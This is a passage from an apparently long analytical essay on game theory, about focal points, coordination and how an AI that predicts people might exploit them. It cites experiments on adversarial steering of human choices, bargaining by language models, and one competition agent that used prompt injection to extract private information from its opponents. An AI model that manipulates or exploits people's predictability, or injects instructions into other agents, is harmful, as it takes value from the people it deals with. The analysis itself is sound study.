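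In a pure coordination game, no option is safer than another. If the traveller goes to the clock and the car isn't there, she gets nothing, but she would also get nothing at any other exit without a car, so she risks nothing by following her habit. In the stag hunt, total war guarantees the human at least 0.1, while restraint guarantees her nothing, so distrust gives her a reason to abandon the limit even if she knows exactly where it lies.

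She might reason differently if she knew that the AI predicts her. Suppose the AI predicts her choice correctly with probability *a*, whichever choice she makes, and then does what it expects her to do. Her average payoff is 0.4*a* from restraint and 0.1*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0.3 − 0.2*a* from total war. Restraint is better whenever *a* is above 0.5, so the AI would only have to predict her slightly better than chance.

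One objection to this reasoning is that her choice cannot change what the AI has already decided. The reasoning is more convincing if the AI can wait and respond to what she does. Either way, she has to believe that the AI predicts her well and that it prefers mutual restraint to attacking a restrained opponent. If it preferred to attack, correctly predicting her restraint would make it more confident that an attack would succeed. So she still needs an expectation about the AI, though she doesn't have to know what it finds salient.

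### Two problems behind missing focal points

Goldstein's phrase "missing focal points" covers two separate problems. The first is that the AI may not know where humans draw the line, such as whether they would regard an attack on a power station that supplies a hospital as an attack on civilians. Prediction solves this problem, because an AI can learn even an arbitrary human limit from what people have said and done. Not knowing human limits is probably not the main obstacle for the AIs Goldstein has in mind. He cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4, now an old model, outperformed humans on most tests of understanding other people's beliefs and goals.

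Humans may also have nothing comparable to spare in return. Goldstein's table assumes that each side has a form of restraint that benefits the other. If the human has none, because the AI has no civilians, cities or territory for her to spare, her limited-war row disappears from the table and the AI faces a total war whatever it does. It then gets 0.1 by fighting a total war and 0 by showing restraint. Better prediction doesn't change these payoffs, so the AI may know that humans want it to spare their cities and still have no reason to do so.

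There would probably still be things that humans could agree not to destroy. AIs need computers and electricity, and Goldstein himself expects conflicts over access to important information. But no number of data centres obviously corresponds to a city, and humans who can't predict the AI may not know which losses it would care about. The AI's knowledge of human limits doesn't help with this, because humans lack knowledge of the AI.

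### Announcements and track records

A defender of adoption might reply that the AI can announce that it will keep to human limits. Lewis considered agreement an especially good source of mutual expectations. He thought people could coordinate by declaring their present intentions, without promising anything, since each would then do best by acting as the others expected.

Schelling thought even a one-way message could be enough for coordination. In one version of his letter game, one player proposed the letter R before the organiser stopped all communication. Five of the eight players who proposed R then chose it, as did eight of the nine who received the proposal. The receivers had not agreed to R, but nobody had suggested another letter.

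An announcement is easiest to believe when interests coincide. An AI that planned to send the car to the loading bay would gain nothing by announcing that it would go to the clock, so the traveller has little reason to doubt the announcement. In the stag hunt, an AI that planned a total war would get 0.3 if the human showed restraint and only 0.1 if she didn't. It would therefore benefit from her trust, just as an AI that planned to show restraint would. Since either could announce restraint, she learns little from the announcement about what the AI plans to do.

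The announcement may still have some value. If the AI expects her to believe the announcement, its best response is to do what it announced. But she has to believe that the AI expects this, and she had no basis for that kind of higher-order expectation in the first place.

A binding promise would be stronger because, as Lewis pointed out, it can change the payoffs so much that keeping it becomes the best choice whatever the other side does. In Goldstein's table, any penalty above 0.1 for breaking the promise would have this effect on the AI. The human could then safely show restraint too, provided she knew about the penalty and believed somebody could enforce it during a war. Lewis regarded such promises as a way to remove a coordination problem rather than solve it.

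The AI could also build a record of restraint. In *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), Cubitt and Sugden emphasise how much Lewis's conventions depend on people learning from past cases. A record is better evidence than an announcement because the AI has to give up some of its payoff to build one. Each time it shows restraint and the human doesn't, it gets 0 instead of 0.1. If she eventually responds with restraint, it gets 0.4 instead of 0.1, so one round of mutual restraint makes up for three unreturned rounds. An AI that looks far enough ahead therefore has a reason to go first. But an AI that follows adoption can't do this, because it has to match the total war it predicts she will choose.

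The human also has to judge which new cases the record covers. Lewis noted that any precedent resembles a new situation in countless ways. Suppose a phone call is cut off and the person who made it rings back. Later the other person calls, and they are cut off again. The precedent could mean that the same person should ring back as before, or that whoever made the call should. People usually manage because they notice the same similarities. An AI that has spared hospitals may or may not spare a warehouse full of medicine. It can predict what the human would consider similar, but she doesn't know whether it will act on that prediction. A longer and more varied record would rule out some of the possibilities.

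Goldstein's worry about shifts in power also gives humans reason to be cautious about relying on an AI's old record, since an AI may behave well while it is weak and stop when it no longer needs to. Before the first war between humans and AIs, any record would have to come from smaller disputes, which may be too different from a war to reassure anyone.

Announcements and track records both work by giving the human an expectation about the AI, so anyone who relies on them concedes that the AI predicting the human is not enough in an assurance game. The concession is fairly modest, because the human only needs to be confident that the AI will respect a particular limit. The AI can remain unpredictable in most other ways.

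### Creating symmetry on purpose

Goldstein's remedies aim to give humans something comparable that they could refrain from attacking. One comes from Leo Szilard, who in 1955 proposed publishing "price lists" for acts of war. Goldstein suggests that such a list might match each human city to a cluster of computers that the AI would lose if it attacked the city. Both sides would then know what counted as a response in kind, which would make tit for tat possible again. Because the list would be public, it could also serve as a basis for common knowledge in Lewis's sense, provided each side had reason to think the other understood it the same way.

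The human could then expect the AI to show restraint if she believed it valued the computers enough. This might be hard to judge, especially if the AI could move its work elsewhere. If the computers were in a human city, humans would also endanger their own civilians by carrying out the threat.

Goldstein also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. Both sides could see its boundary, and each would have land to lose. This fits Schelling's point that water makes a conspicuous boundary and that an attack across it clearly breaks a tacit agreement. A territory could therefore restore expectations on both sides, but only if AIs kept something there that they cared about. Goldstein notes that they may not value physical territory much.

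Another proposal is to distinguish clearly between civilian and military AIs. Humans could then spare the civilian ones, as long as they could tell the two apart and the civilian AIs couldn't easily join the fighting.

These measures would give humans something they could choose to spare and a reason to expect restraint in return, but they wouldn't help the AI predict humans better. They therefore rest on the view that coordination needs expectations on both sides. Goldstein's most ambitious suggestion is to design AIs that resemble humans, perhaps even with physical bodies. If these AIs also reasoned like humans, people could predict them much as they predict each other, and prediction would no longer be one-sided.

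## The view that the better predictor will exploit the human

On the first two views, the worst that can happen to a well-predicted human is that coordination fails. On the third, coordination can succeed and still leave her worse off than she would be with a human partner, because the AI uses its predictions to take more for itself. The AI can also gain without exploiting anyone, as when a driverless car finds the traveller more often than a friend would and both sides do better.

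### Opposed interests

The danger is plainest in a game with no shared interest at all. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins a penny from the other if the sides match and loses a penny if they differ. Suppose the AI wins on a match and predicts the human's choice with accuracy *a*. It shows the side it expects her to show, so it wins a share *a* of the rounds, and its average gain per round is

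*a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1

At 70 per cent accuracy, the AI wins 70 rounds in 100 and takes a net 40 pennies from the human. Against a partner who could only guess, she would break even on average.

She can defend herself completely by tossing the coin and showing whatever comes up, because nobody can then predict her more than half the time. People can sometimes get close to this without a coin. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, had people play rock, paper, scissors against computer opponents. When the opponent had no pattern to exploit, the participants played almost at random, although earlier research had usually found that people repeat choices that win and drop choices that lose.

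This defence doesn't work in games where the players also need to agree. A traveller who picks an exit at random to avoid being exploited also makes it hard for the other player to find her.

### Offers at the lowest acceptable level

Suppose the AI has 100 to divide and makes the human a single offer. If she refuses, both get nothing. The AI knows she will accept 30 or more, so it offers 30 and keeps 70, which is 20 more than it would keep if it offered 50.

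A human proposer might offer her more, simply because he doesn't know her threshold. Suppose that a third of people accept anything from 10 upwards, a third hold out for 30 and a third hold out for 50. A proposer who can't tell them apart expects to keep

- 1/3 × 90 = 30 if he offers 10,
- 2/3 × 70 ≈ 47 if he offers 30, and
- 1 × 50 = 50 if he offers 50.

He therefore offers everyone 50, even if he cares only about his own share. An AI that knows each person's threshold offers exactly that amount, 10, 30 or 50, and keeps 70 on average. The human proposer's ignorance of the thresholds had protected people who would have accepted less than 50. With the AI, the least demanding people get 40 less than he would have given them, the middle group gets 20 less, and the most demanding lose nothing.

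Better prediction can also help people in this game. If only a tenth of them refused anything below 50 and the rest were split evenly between the other two thresholds, a human proposer would do best to offer 30. The tenth who required 50 would refuse and get nothing, whereas the AI would offer them 50.

### Choosing among several focal points

In tacit bargaining, the AI may have more than one focal point to choose from. Suppose a household and a company share a well during a drought. Each has to name a division of 100 units of water without talking to the other, and an AI chooses for the company. If they name the same division, it takes effect, and if not, both get nothing. Three divisions stand out:

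| Division | Household gets | Company gets | Share of households that name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 40% |
| According to need | 60 | 40 | 20% |
| Same as last year | 35 | 65 | 40% |

The AI knows these shares but not what this household will do. It expects 0.4 × 50 = 20 units from naming the equal split, 0.2 × 40 = 8 from naming the division by need, and 0.4 × 65 = 26 from naming last year's division. It names last year's division, although the equal split was just as likely to match the household's choice.

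If a person with the same habits as the households had chosen for the company, the two sides would have agreed 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 36 per cent of the time, and the household would have received 0.16 × 50 + 0.04 × 60 + 0.16 × 35 = 16 units on average. With the AI, the two sides agree more often, 40 per cent of the time, but the household receives less, an average of 0.4 × 35 = 14 units.

The AI can do this only because its prediction is imperfect. If it knew that a particular household would name the equal split, its best response would be to name it too. An AI that predicted every household correctly would always name the same division as the household, and the households would average 0.4 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.4 × 35 = 46 units, so being predictable can help the households. The risk of exploitation is greatest when the human hasn't made up her mind. If the AI could propose a division first,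 and the household would accept any of the three, the AI would propose last year's division and get 65 units every time.

### Arranging the options

An AI that controls how the options appear can go further and make its own favourite stand out. Changing their order may be enough. In Zuckerman and colleagues' coin question, 77 per cent of students chose heads when it came first, and 45 per cent did when it came second.

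Suppose people choose between two options as they choose between heads and tails. If both players choose the option that resembles heads, the AI gets 70 and the human gets 30. If both choose the other option, the AI gets 30 and the human gets 70. When the AI lists its preferred option first and then chooses it, the human matches it 77 per cent of the time and averages 23. When the other option is listed first and the human's partner is another person with the same habits, they match only about 51 per cent of the time, but she averages 27.

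The result depends on how unequal the options are. If they paid 60 and 40 instead, she would average 31 with the AI and 26 with the other person. The AI would still get more than she did, but the extra matches would leave her better off than with the other person, so this wouldn't count as exploitation. The students also had nothing to lose by saying heads. People might be less influenced by the order of a list if following it meant losing 40 units.

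Labels can have a similar effect on a language model. In *The Negotiation Trap*, Engel used GPT-4o as the subject of an experiment on contract terms. A supplier always earned more by offering a choice of terms than by offering every customer the same terms. The extra profit was larger when the least protective terms were labelled "default" and the more protective ones "upgrade". People may not respond in the same way, though sellers have long acted as if they do.

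Judged by how often the players match, these last two mechanisms appear to improve coordination. Agreement rises from 36 to 40 per cent at the well and from 51 to 77 per cent on the reordered list. The AI breaks no agreement, and the human gets the option she chose. Her loss is harder to detect than a loss at matching pennies, where the loser can count her coins. An observer would have to know the payoffs and work out what she would have received with another partner or another order, and the coordination index contains none of this information.

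### The agent at the Bargaining Table

Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer (2020), in *Using a Stochastic Agent Model to Optimize Performance*, built an agent that predicts people in a tacit game and uses the predictions to raise its own score. The game, the Bargaining Table, has a 9-by-9 board with two squares, one for each player, and several discs, each worth some number of points. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the squares. If they assign a disc to the same square, that square's owner gets the disc's full value. If they disagree, each player loses 20 per cent of the disc's value.

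The focal solution is to assign each disc to the nearest square. A greedy player claims every disc instead. Suppose one disc, worth 5, lies near the agent's square and another, worth 4, lies near the human's. The payoffs are then as follows, with the agent's first:

| Human's assignment | Agent plays focal | Agent plays greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Each disc to the nearest square | 5, 4 | 4.2, −0.8 |
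| Both discs to herself | −1, 3 | −1.8, −1.8 |
| Both discs to the agent | 4.2, −0.8 | 9, 0 |

The agent gains from claiming a disc nearer to the human's square only in the last row, where she gives it up. Let *q* be the probability that she gives up such a disc, and let its value be 1. With a penalty of 20 per cent, the agent expects *q* − 0.2(1 − *q*) from claiming the disc and −0.2*q* from leaving it to her. Claiming is better when 1.4*q* > 0.2, or when *q* is above about 14 per cent. With a penalty of 90 per cent, *q* would have to be above about 32 per cent. A smaller penalty therefore gives the agent more reason to claim discs nearer to the human's square.

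To predict when people would follow the focal solution, Mizrahi and colleagues recorded 38 students playing ten random boards each, for 380 observations. They also measured each student's social value orientation, which is how a person weighs their own payoff against someone else's. The students divided resources between themselves and another person in six tasks, and the researchers summarised each student's answers as an angle, which was larger for more generous students. The other inputs to the prediction described the board, such as how much nearer each disc was to one square than the other, and what share of the points the player would get under the focal solution.

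The model combined many decision trees. It predicted correctly whether a student would play focal in 85 per cent of cases with the angle and in 67.89 per cent without it. The students departed from the focal solution in 249 of the 380 cases, so the second figure is only slightly better than the 65.5 per cent that a program would have scored by always predicting a departure. Nearly all of the model's improvement over that baseline came from the angle, which gave it information about the individual student.

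The 85 per cent figure may be too high for students the model wasn't trained on. The researchers tested the model on random sets of observations, so the training data could include other boards played by the same student. Because each student has her own angle, the model may partly have learnt to recognise individuals.

The agent chooses randomly between playing focal and playing greedy, rather than always choosing the policy with the higher expected score. It plays focal with the probability that the model assigns to the partner playing focal on the current board. If that estimate is 0.7, the agent plays focal 70 per cent of the time.

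Another 93 students then played ten fixed boards, on which each player would have earned 52 points in total if both had always played focal. The researchers calculated what the agent would have scored in place of one player, using the recorded choices of the 52 students on one side of the table and the 41 on the other. On average, the agent scored more than the students had scored against each other. It also outscored an agent that always played focal, one that always played greedy, and one that shared or grabbed according to the partner's angle alone.

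Mizrahi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the students was not quite even, because the agent knew its partner's social value orientation and the students didn't. But this inequality makes the experiment interesting for the pessimistic view.

### Whether the partners lost

The agent's higher score doesn't show that it exploited its partners, whose points Mizrahi and colleagues don't report. In the example with two discs, an agent whose partner gives it both discs gains 4.8 points by switching from focal to greedy play. The partner also gains 0.8 points, because the two no longer disagree about the second disc.

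The rules limit what the agent's partners could have earned. When the agent plays greedy, it never assigns a disc to its partner, so she can score at most zero on that board. When it plays focal, she can get at most the discs nearest to her. If the 93 students played focal as often as the first 38 did, in about 34.5 per cent of cases, then the agent did too, approximately. Its partners could then have averaged at most 0.345 × 52 ≈ 18 points over the ten boards, assuming the boards on which it played focal were worth about as much as the rest.

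So the partners were worse off with the agent if students who played each other averaged more than about 18 points. That seems quite possible, since 18 points is barely a third of what they would have earned by always playing focal. But students who often disagreed may have earned little from each other too, so exploitation is likely but the experiment doesn't prove it.

It also shows that the greedy agent sometimes profited from students' generosity. The greedy agent scored more on average than the focal agent, and the two differ only on discs that the focal agent leaves to its partner. The students must therefore have given up more than one in seven of those discs, weighted by value. Since the model predicts only whether someone will depart from the focal solution, it can't distinguish a student who would give discs away from one who would claim them all. An agent that could tell them apart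 would earn more by exploiting the generous students.

### Steering people with a model of their habits

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested more directly whether a program could exploit people's predictability. They trained a neural network on records of people performing a task until it could predict the next choice from the earlier ones. They then trained a second program, the adversary, on this simulated person, rewarding it whenever it brought about the result they wanted. Finally, they used the adversary on real people.

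In one task, participants repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and some choices earned a small reward. The adversary had to make people prefer one square while placing exactly 25 rewards behind each. It placed the favoured square's rewards when people were likely to choose that square, and used up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose it. The 157 participants chose the favoured square 70 per cent of the time.

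In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, and it had no information about the individual player. People made 11.7 errors on average against the adversary, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes appeared at random.

Of the three, a trust game with ten rounds was the closest to a mixed-motive game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and could send some to a trustee. The researchers tripled whatever she sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. If she sent 10 units, for example, the trustee received 30, and returning 10 would leave both players with 20. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings as trustee returned a lot at first to win the investor's trust, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more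 than a trustee that repaid random amounts.

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to make the two players' earnings as equal as possible. Using the same model of human investors, it produced a smaller earnings gap than random repayments did. A good model of people can therefore be used to make outcomes fairer as well as to exploit them. The experiment also had no human trustees for comparison, and a selfish human might have exploited the investors' trust in much the same way.

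### AI negotiators against people and weaker agents

More recent experiments use language models that bargain in words, and direct tests against people have had mixed results. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by Chen and Huang in which human retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with language models acting as suppliers. Most of the results resembled those of negotiations between humans, but the models got higher prices and a larger share of the gains when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

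Fu and colleagues had participants divide 100 points with another person or with an AI agent based on GPT. People became more willing to accept unfair offers from the AI when its earnings might benefit another participant. The lowest offer a person will accept can therefore depend on who she thinks will receive the money. An AI that knew this could lower that minimum by mentioning the people it works for, and then offer her less.

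The evidence that weaker AI agents lose to stronger ones is clearer. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated negotiations in which language models bought and sold real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. The baseline was negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models. Compared with this baseline, weaker models paid between 1 and 2 per cent more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 and took in 9.5 per cent less on average when selling to it. The worst seller, GPT-3.5, took in 14 per cent less.

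Some of the negotiations looked like extraction up to a threshold. Sellers asked for the buyer's budget early, and many buyers revealed it despite being told not to unless necessary. The sellers then based their offers on that figure, even when it was higher than the list price, and some buyers accepted. But the sellers didn't need to predict the budget, because the buyers had disclosed it.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded real belongings for them in an office marketplace without consulting them again. Two of the four parallel runs randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. One lab-grown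 ruby sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and for $35 when Haiku was.

### How much of the gain comes from prediction

A stronger model may predict the other side better, but it may also set a better opening price, argue more persuasively or make fewer mistakes. For the ruby, Opus initially asked for $60 and Haiku for $40, so their prices were already $20 apart before either had to respond to a buyer. Neither Anthropic nor Zhu and colleagues measured how well the models predicted each other.

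To isolate the effect of prediction, researchers have to change what an agent knows about its partner and nothing else about the agent. Dezfouli and colleagues came close to this when they tested two adversaries against their model of human choices. The adversary trained on that model steered the simulated people to the favoured square 76 per cent of the time, while the one trained on a standard learning algorithm managed 58 per cent. The difference probably comes from having the right model of people. It can't come from persuasive language, because the adversaries couldn't talk to anyone.

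*When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tests whether a model can predict how much a consumer would pay, but not whether a seller can use that prediction to exploit the consumer. Alavi and Nozari gave a language model a description of a consumer, with no budget, and had it shop for headphones. A second model read the conversation with the seller and estimated the most the consumer would pay. When the maximum that the researchers intended for the consumer rose by $100, the estimate also rose by about $100. Removing clues about the consumer's job and lifestyle from the conversation made little difference, because the way the first model shopped still revealed how much the consumer would pay.

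The estimates were still wrong by $48 on average, for maximums that ranged from $50 to $500. A seller who charged each consumer exactly the estimated maximum would often ask too much and lose the sale. Alavi and Nozari didn't have the seller set prices, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the consumer's money such a seller would get.

A seller can also discover the threshold while it bargains. In the simulated trades in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the best sellers opened far above their costs and came down gradually, so different buyers paid different prices. Buyers who made quick concessions revealed what they were willing to pay. A seller can do this without an advance model of the buyer, as long as it is patient and the buyer gives in.

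Other gains don't come from predicting people. MIT Sloan describes a competition between AI negotiators in which one of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which gets a language model to follow instructions hidden in the conversation. The agent was trying to make its opponents reveal private information. A person would probably find such a request odd and not comply.

Current models also may not have the advantage in prediction that the pessimistic view assumes. *LLM Rationalis?* compares four language models with human negotiators. The humans adapted to the situation and inferred their opponents' positions, while the models tended to make extreme offers whatever their bargaining power. Better models didn't negotiate better. Larger models did have an advantage in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, but they faced other models, and a model can beat a weaker one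 without understanding people well.

### What the view has to assume

An AI will exploit the human only if it aims for a larger share. Being able to predict the human doesn't give it this aim, as the fair and selfish adversaries in the trust game show. Not every language model bargains hard by default, either. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives the example of a baby product with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. An untrained model sold it for $19.00, capturing 1.5 per cent of the possible profit. After training with profit as the reward, the model approached all three buyers, held its price and captured 84.7 per cent. Firms that deploy sales agents have an obvious reason to train them this way. A driverless car rewarded for finding passengers quickly has no such aim unless it is also rewarded for choosing exits that save the company money.

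The human also has to be unaware of the exploitation or have no better response to it. People often don't notice. In Anthropic's marketplace, participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

People who know they face an AI may bargain harder from the start. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), human players who faced one opponent labeled "Human" and one labeled "AI" offered an average of 3.3 points to the first and 2.4 to the second. Harder bargaining would offset some of the AI's advantage, although an AI that predicted low offers could prepare for them.

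Noticing helps most when the human can change her behaviour without losing much. She can toss a coin in matching pennies, and she can stop investing in the trust game once the repayments fall. At the well, noticing may make things worse. If a household learns that the company's AI always names last year's division, its best choice is to name it too, because it then gets 35 units of water instead of none.

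## Who gains when interests partly conflict

When two players want to agree but prefer different agreements, accurate prediction can favour the player who can't predict the other. An AI that predicted the division each household at the well would name would have to name the same one to reach agreement.

### How sure the AI must be before it gives way

Suppose only two exits at the station are open. The traveller prefers exit A, which is near her platform, and the AI does better at exit B, where the car can park for free. If they go to different exits, both get 0. If they meet, each gets 1, plus an extra *d* for the traveller at A or for the AI at B. The number *d* measures how far their interests conflict, and when it is 0, the game is pure coordination.

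Let *p* be the probability that she goes to A. The AI expects *p* × 1 from sending the car to A and (1 − *p*)(1 + *d*) from sending it to B. It should choose A when

*p* > (1 − *p*)(1 + *d*)

*p*(2 + *d*) > 1 + *d*

*p* > (1 + *d*)/(2 + *d*)

The threshold is 1/2 when *d* is 0, 2/3 when *d* is 1 and 4/5 when *d* is 3. It approaches 1 as the conflict grows but never reaches it. An AI that is certain she will go to A therefore sends the car there, however much it prefers B.

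The traveller benefits from being predicted, because an accurate predictor meets her at whichever exit she picks, so she gets its full value. If neither player can predict the other and no exit stands out, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to choose their own favourite with probability (1 + *d*)/(2 + *d*). With *d* = 1, they meet only 4 times in 9, and each gets 2/3 on average. With a predictor, she would get 1 even if she always chose the predictor's favourite exit.

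She can still lose the larger share by distrusting the AI. Let *r* be the probability she gives to the car being at A. She expects *r*(1 + *d*) from going to A and 1 − *r* from going to B, so she should go to B only if *r* is below 1/(2 + *d*), which is one in three when *d* is 1 and one in five when *d* is 3. If she thinks the AI is greedy enough to put *r* below that threshold, she walks to B. The AI predicts this and sends the car to B, where she expected it. She gets 1, although she would have got 1 + *d* by insisting on A. Her distrust lowers her own payoff and raises the AI's, whereas in the stag hunt it lowered both.

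As in the well example, an uncertain AI may do more harm than an accurate one. Suppose that *d* is 3 and that three-quarters of travellers go to A, but the AI can't tell which ones. Since 75 per cent is below the threshold of 80 per cent, the AI sends the car to B every time. It gets 0.25 × 4 = 1 on average, and the travellers get 0.25. If it had always chosen A, it would have got 0.75 and the travellers would have got 3, so the AI exploits them for an average gain of only 0.25. A human partner who chose A as often as the travellers do would have left them with about 2.3.

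### The paradox of omniscience

The political scientist Steven Brams (2007), in *Superior Beings*, a book first published in 1983, used game theory to ask how a being with powers such as omniscience would act differently from people. He found that omniscience can be a handicap, and called this the paradox of omniscience. His main example is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight on. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the AI's ranking first:

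| | Human swerves | Human drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **AI swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **AI drives straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The AI's best response is to drive straight if it predicts that the human will swerve, and to swerve if it predicts that she will drive straight. A human who understands this knows that she will get the outcome she ranks 4 if she drives straight and the one she ranks 2 if she swerves. She drives straight, and the AI has to yield. An ordinary driver might misjudge her and drive straight too, but the AI won't, so driving straight is safe for her.

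In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of the book, Brams considers the 78 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank all four outcomes without ties. The paradox can arise in six of these, including Chicken, giving the human her best outcome and the predictor a worse one. In two more, the human can secure her second-best outcome at the predictor's expense. Another outcome would be better for both, but they can't reach it because she knows the predictor would respond to her choice in a way that hurts her.

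One condition for this result is that the human knows the AI predicts her. If she doesn't, she may swerve out of ordinary caution, and the AI, predicting this, will drive straight.

She also has to be able to stick to her choice. The AI predicts what she will do, which may differ from what she plans or announces. If she means to drive straight but would lose her nerve at the last second, an accurate AI will predict that she will swerve, so it won't swerve itself.

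Finally, the AI must not have committed itself first, since a commitment would stop it from responding to her.

People who don't know about the prediction may gain or lose from it, depending on their temperament. Suppose that the ranks are amounts of money and that an ordinary driver swerves half the time. A cautious human who always swerves gets 2.5 on average against this driver, but only 2 against an AI that predicts this. A bold human who always drives straight also averages 2.5 against the driver, but gets 4 against the AI. At the station, by contrast, a traveller who always gives way loses nothing to an accurate predictor, because she gets 1 from B whenever her partner is there.

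Brams's remedy is to let the players move and countermove after their first choices. Farsighted players in Chicken then have a reason to stay at the outcome where both swerve. This may describe two cars approaching each other slowly on a narrow road, but it doesn't help when each side chooses only once. Brams also describes a second paradox that further moves may not solve.

### An AI that commits first

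One reply to Brams is that AIs may be able to make commitments that humans can't. The car company could program its cars never to go to exit A and publish the program. The cars would follow this rule even where a person might give in, and the company could make the program hard to change. A traveller who knows about the rule does best to walk to B, so the AI gets 1 + *d*. The AI doesn't need to predict her, and it has to ignore any predictions it does make, because an AI that would go to A whenever it expected her there would not be committed.

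Among people, much weaker signals have a similar effect. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews an experiment by Cooper and co-authors in which two players who agreed got 600 and 200 points, and which agreement they reached decided who got the 600. The players reached the row player's preferred agreement in 19 per cent of cases. This rose to 62 per cent when the row player moved first, without the other player seeing the move, and to 96 per cent when the row player could send a non-binding message. An AI that can speak first may therefore get its way without any special ability to commit itself.

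But the commitment works only if the human knows about it. If the company keeps its rule secret, the traveller may go to A while the car waits at B. In Chicken, a secret commitment leads to a crash. Once the traveller knows the rule, she can predict the AI perfectly, so prediction in this game is no longer one-sided.

She could also refuse to give way. If she would go to A even when the car was certain to be at B, committing to B would gain the AI nothing, and an AI that predicted this would have no reason to commit. The outcome then depends on who can more credibly refuse to give way. A company probably has the advantage, because it deals with thousands of travellers and each concession would encourage others to insist. A single traveller who misses the car may gain a reputation for stubbornness, but it would help her only on her own later journeys.

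### What one-sided simulation does in other games

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) treats one-sided prediction more generally. In its model, one player can give up some payoff to learn what the other will do, then choose a best response. The main example is a person simulating an AI, since people may be able to run a copy of the AI's program. The mathematics is the same if the AI simulates the person.

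If simulation takes more resources than it's worth, nobody uses it and the game is unchanged. If somebody subsidises it, the simulator always uses it, so the simulated player in effect moves first and the simulator responds. Brams's result in Chicken is an example, because moving first is an advantage in that game. It isn't an advantage in every game, so the effect of simulation depends on the payoffs.

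In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation benefits only the simulator, as matching pennies illustrates. The opposite happens in a game that Kovařík and colleagues call the Commitment Game. With the AI as the simulator and its payoff first, it looks like this:

| | Human chooses left | Human chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **AI chooses up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **AI chooses down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

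Without simulation, left is better for the human whatever the AI does, so the AI expects left and chooses down. It gets 2 and she gets 1. With simulation, she knows that the AI will respond to left with down and to right with up. So she chooses right, and she gets 2 while the AI gets 1. The AI would be better off if it couldn't simulate her, or if she didn't know that it could.

Simulation can also help both sides when the only obstacle is a lack of trust. Alice is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes the savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Alice expects it to defect, so she keeps her money in the bank and neither side gains.

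Suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI before she decides. In the new equilibrium, she simulates five times in six and trusts blindly the rest of the time, while Bobble's AI defects 7 per cent of the time. Trusting blindly gives her an average of 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250. Simulating gives her 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, which is also $16,250, so she has no reason to prefer either. Bobble gets $25,000 from cooperating and an average of 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000 from defecting, so it is indifferent too. Both are better off than when Alice kept her money in the bank.

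Cheaper simulation helps because it makes Bobble's AI defect less often, although Alice doesn't simulate more often. At a cost of $1,000, she would still simulate five times in six, but the AI would defect only 1 per cent of the time.

This result applies to an AI that predicts humans only if the AI decides whether to trust the human. For example, an AI lender could lend to an honest borrower whom an ordinary bank would turn away, and both lender and borrower would gain. The result doesn't apply to the stag hunt or the trust game with the selfish adversary, where the human has to decide whether to trust the AI.

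Kovařík and colleagues show that simulation can also hurt both players when cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy. For example, suppose a woman wants to rent a locker from a firm run by an AI, and both gain 2 if she does. The AI could try to open the locker by guessing her code. If it guesses correctly, it gains 3 and she loses 3. If it guesses wrong, an alarm goes off and the AI loses 3. The AI leaves the locker alone if it can't predict the code. If it can, it gains more by robbing her, so she keeps her things at home and both get nothing. She can protect herself by drawing the code at random, but only if the AI can't learn the result.

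All these results assume that the simulator always predicts correctly and then chooses a best response. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that the best-response assumption limits how widely their results apply. That assumption rules out the kind of commitment that would let the AI hold out for exit B.

### Whether people still have a focal point to adopt

An AI that adopts human focal points needs people's choices to be predictable. Schelling expected focal points to work even when players' interests conflict, because their need to agree would outweigh their preferences. *Group behaviour in tacit coordination games with focal points* (Sitzia and Zheng, 2019) quotes his 1957 remark that "beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal." Later experiments suggest that Schelling was too optimistic.

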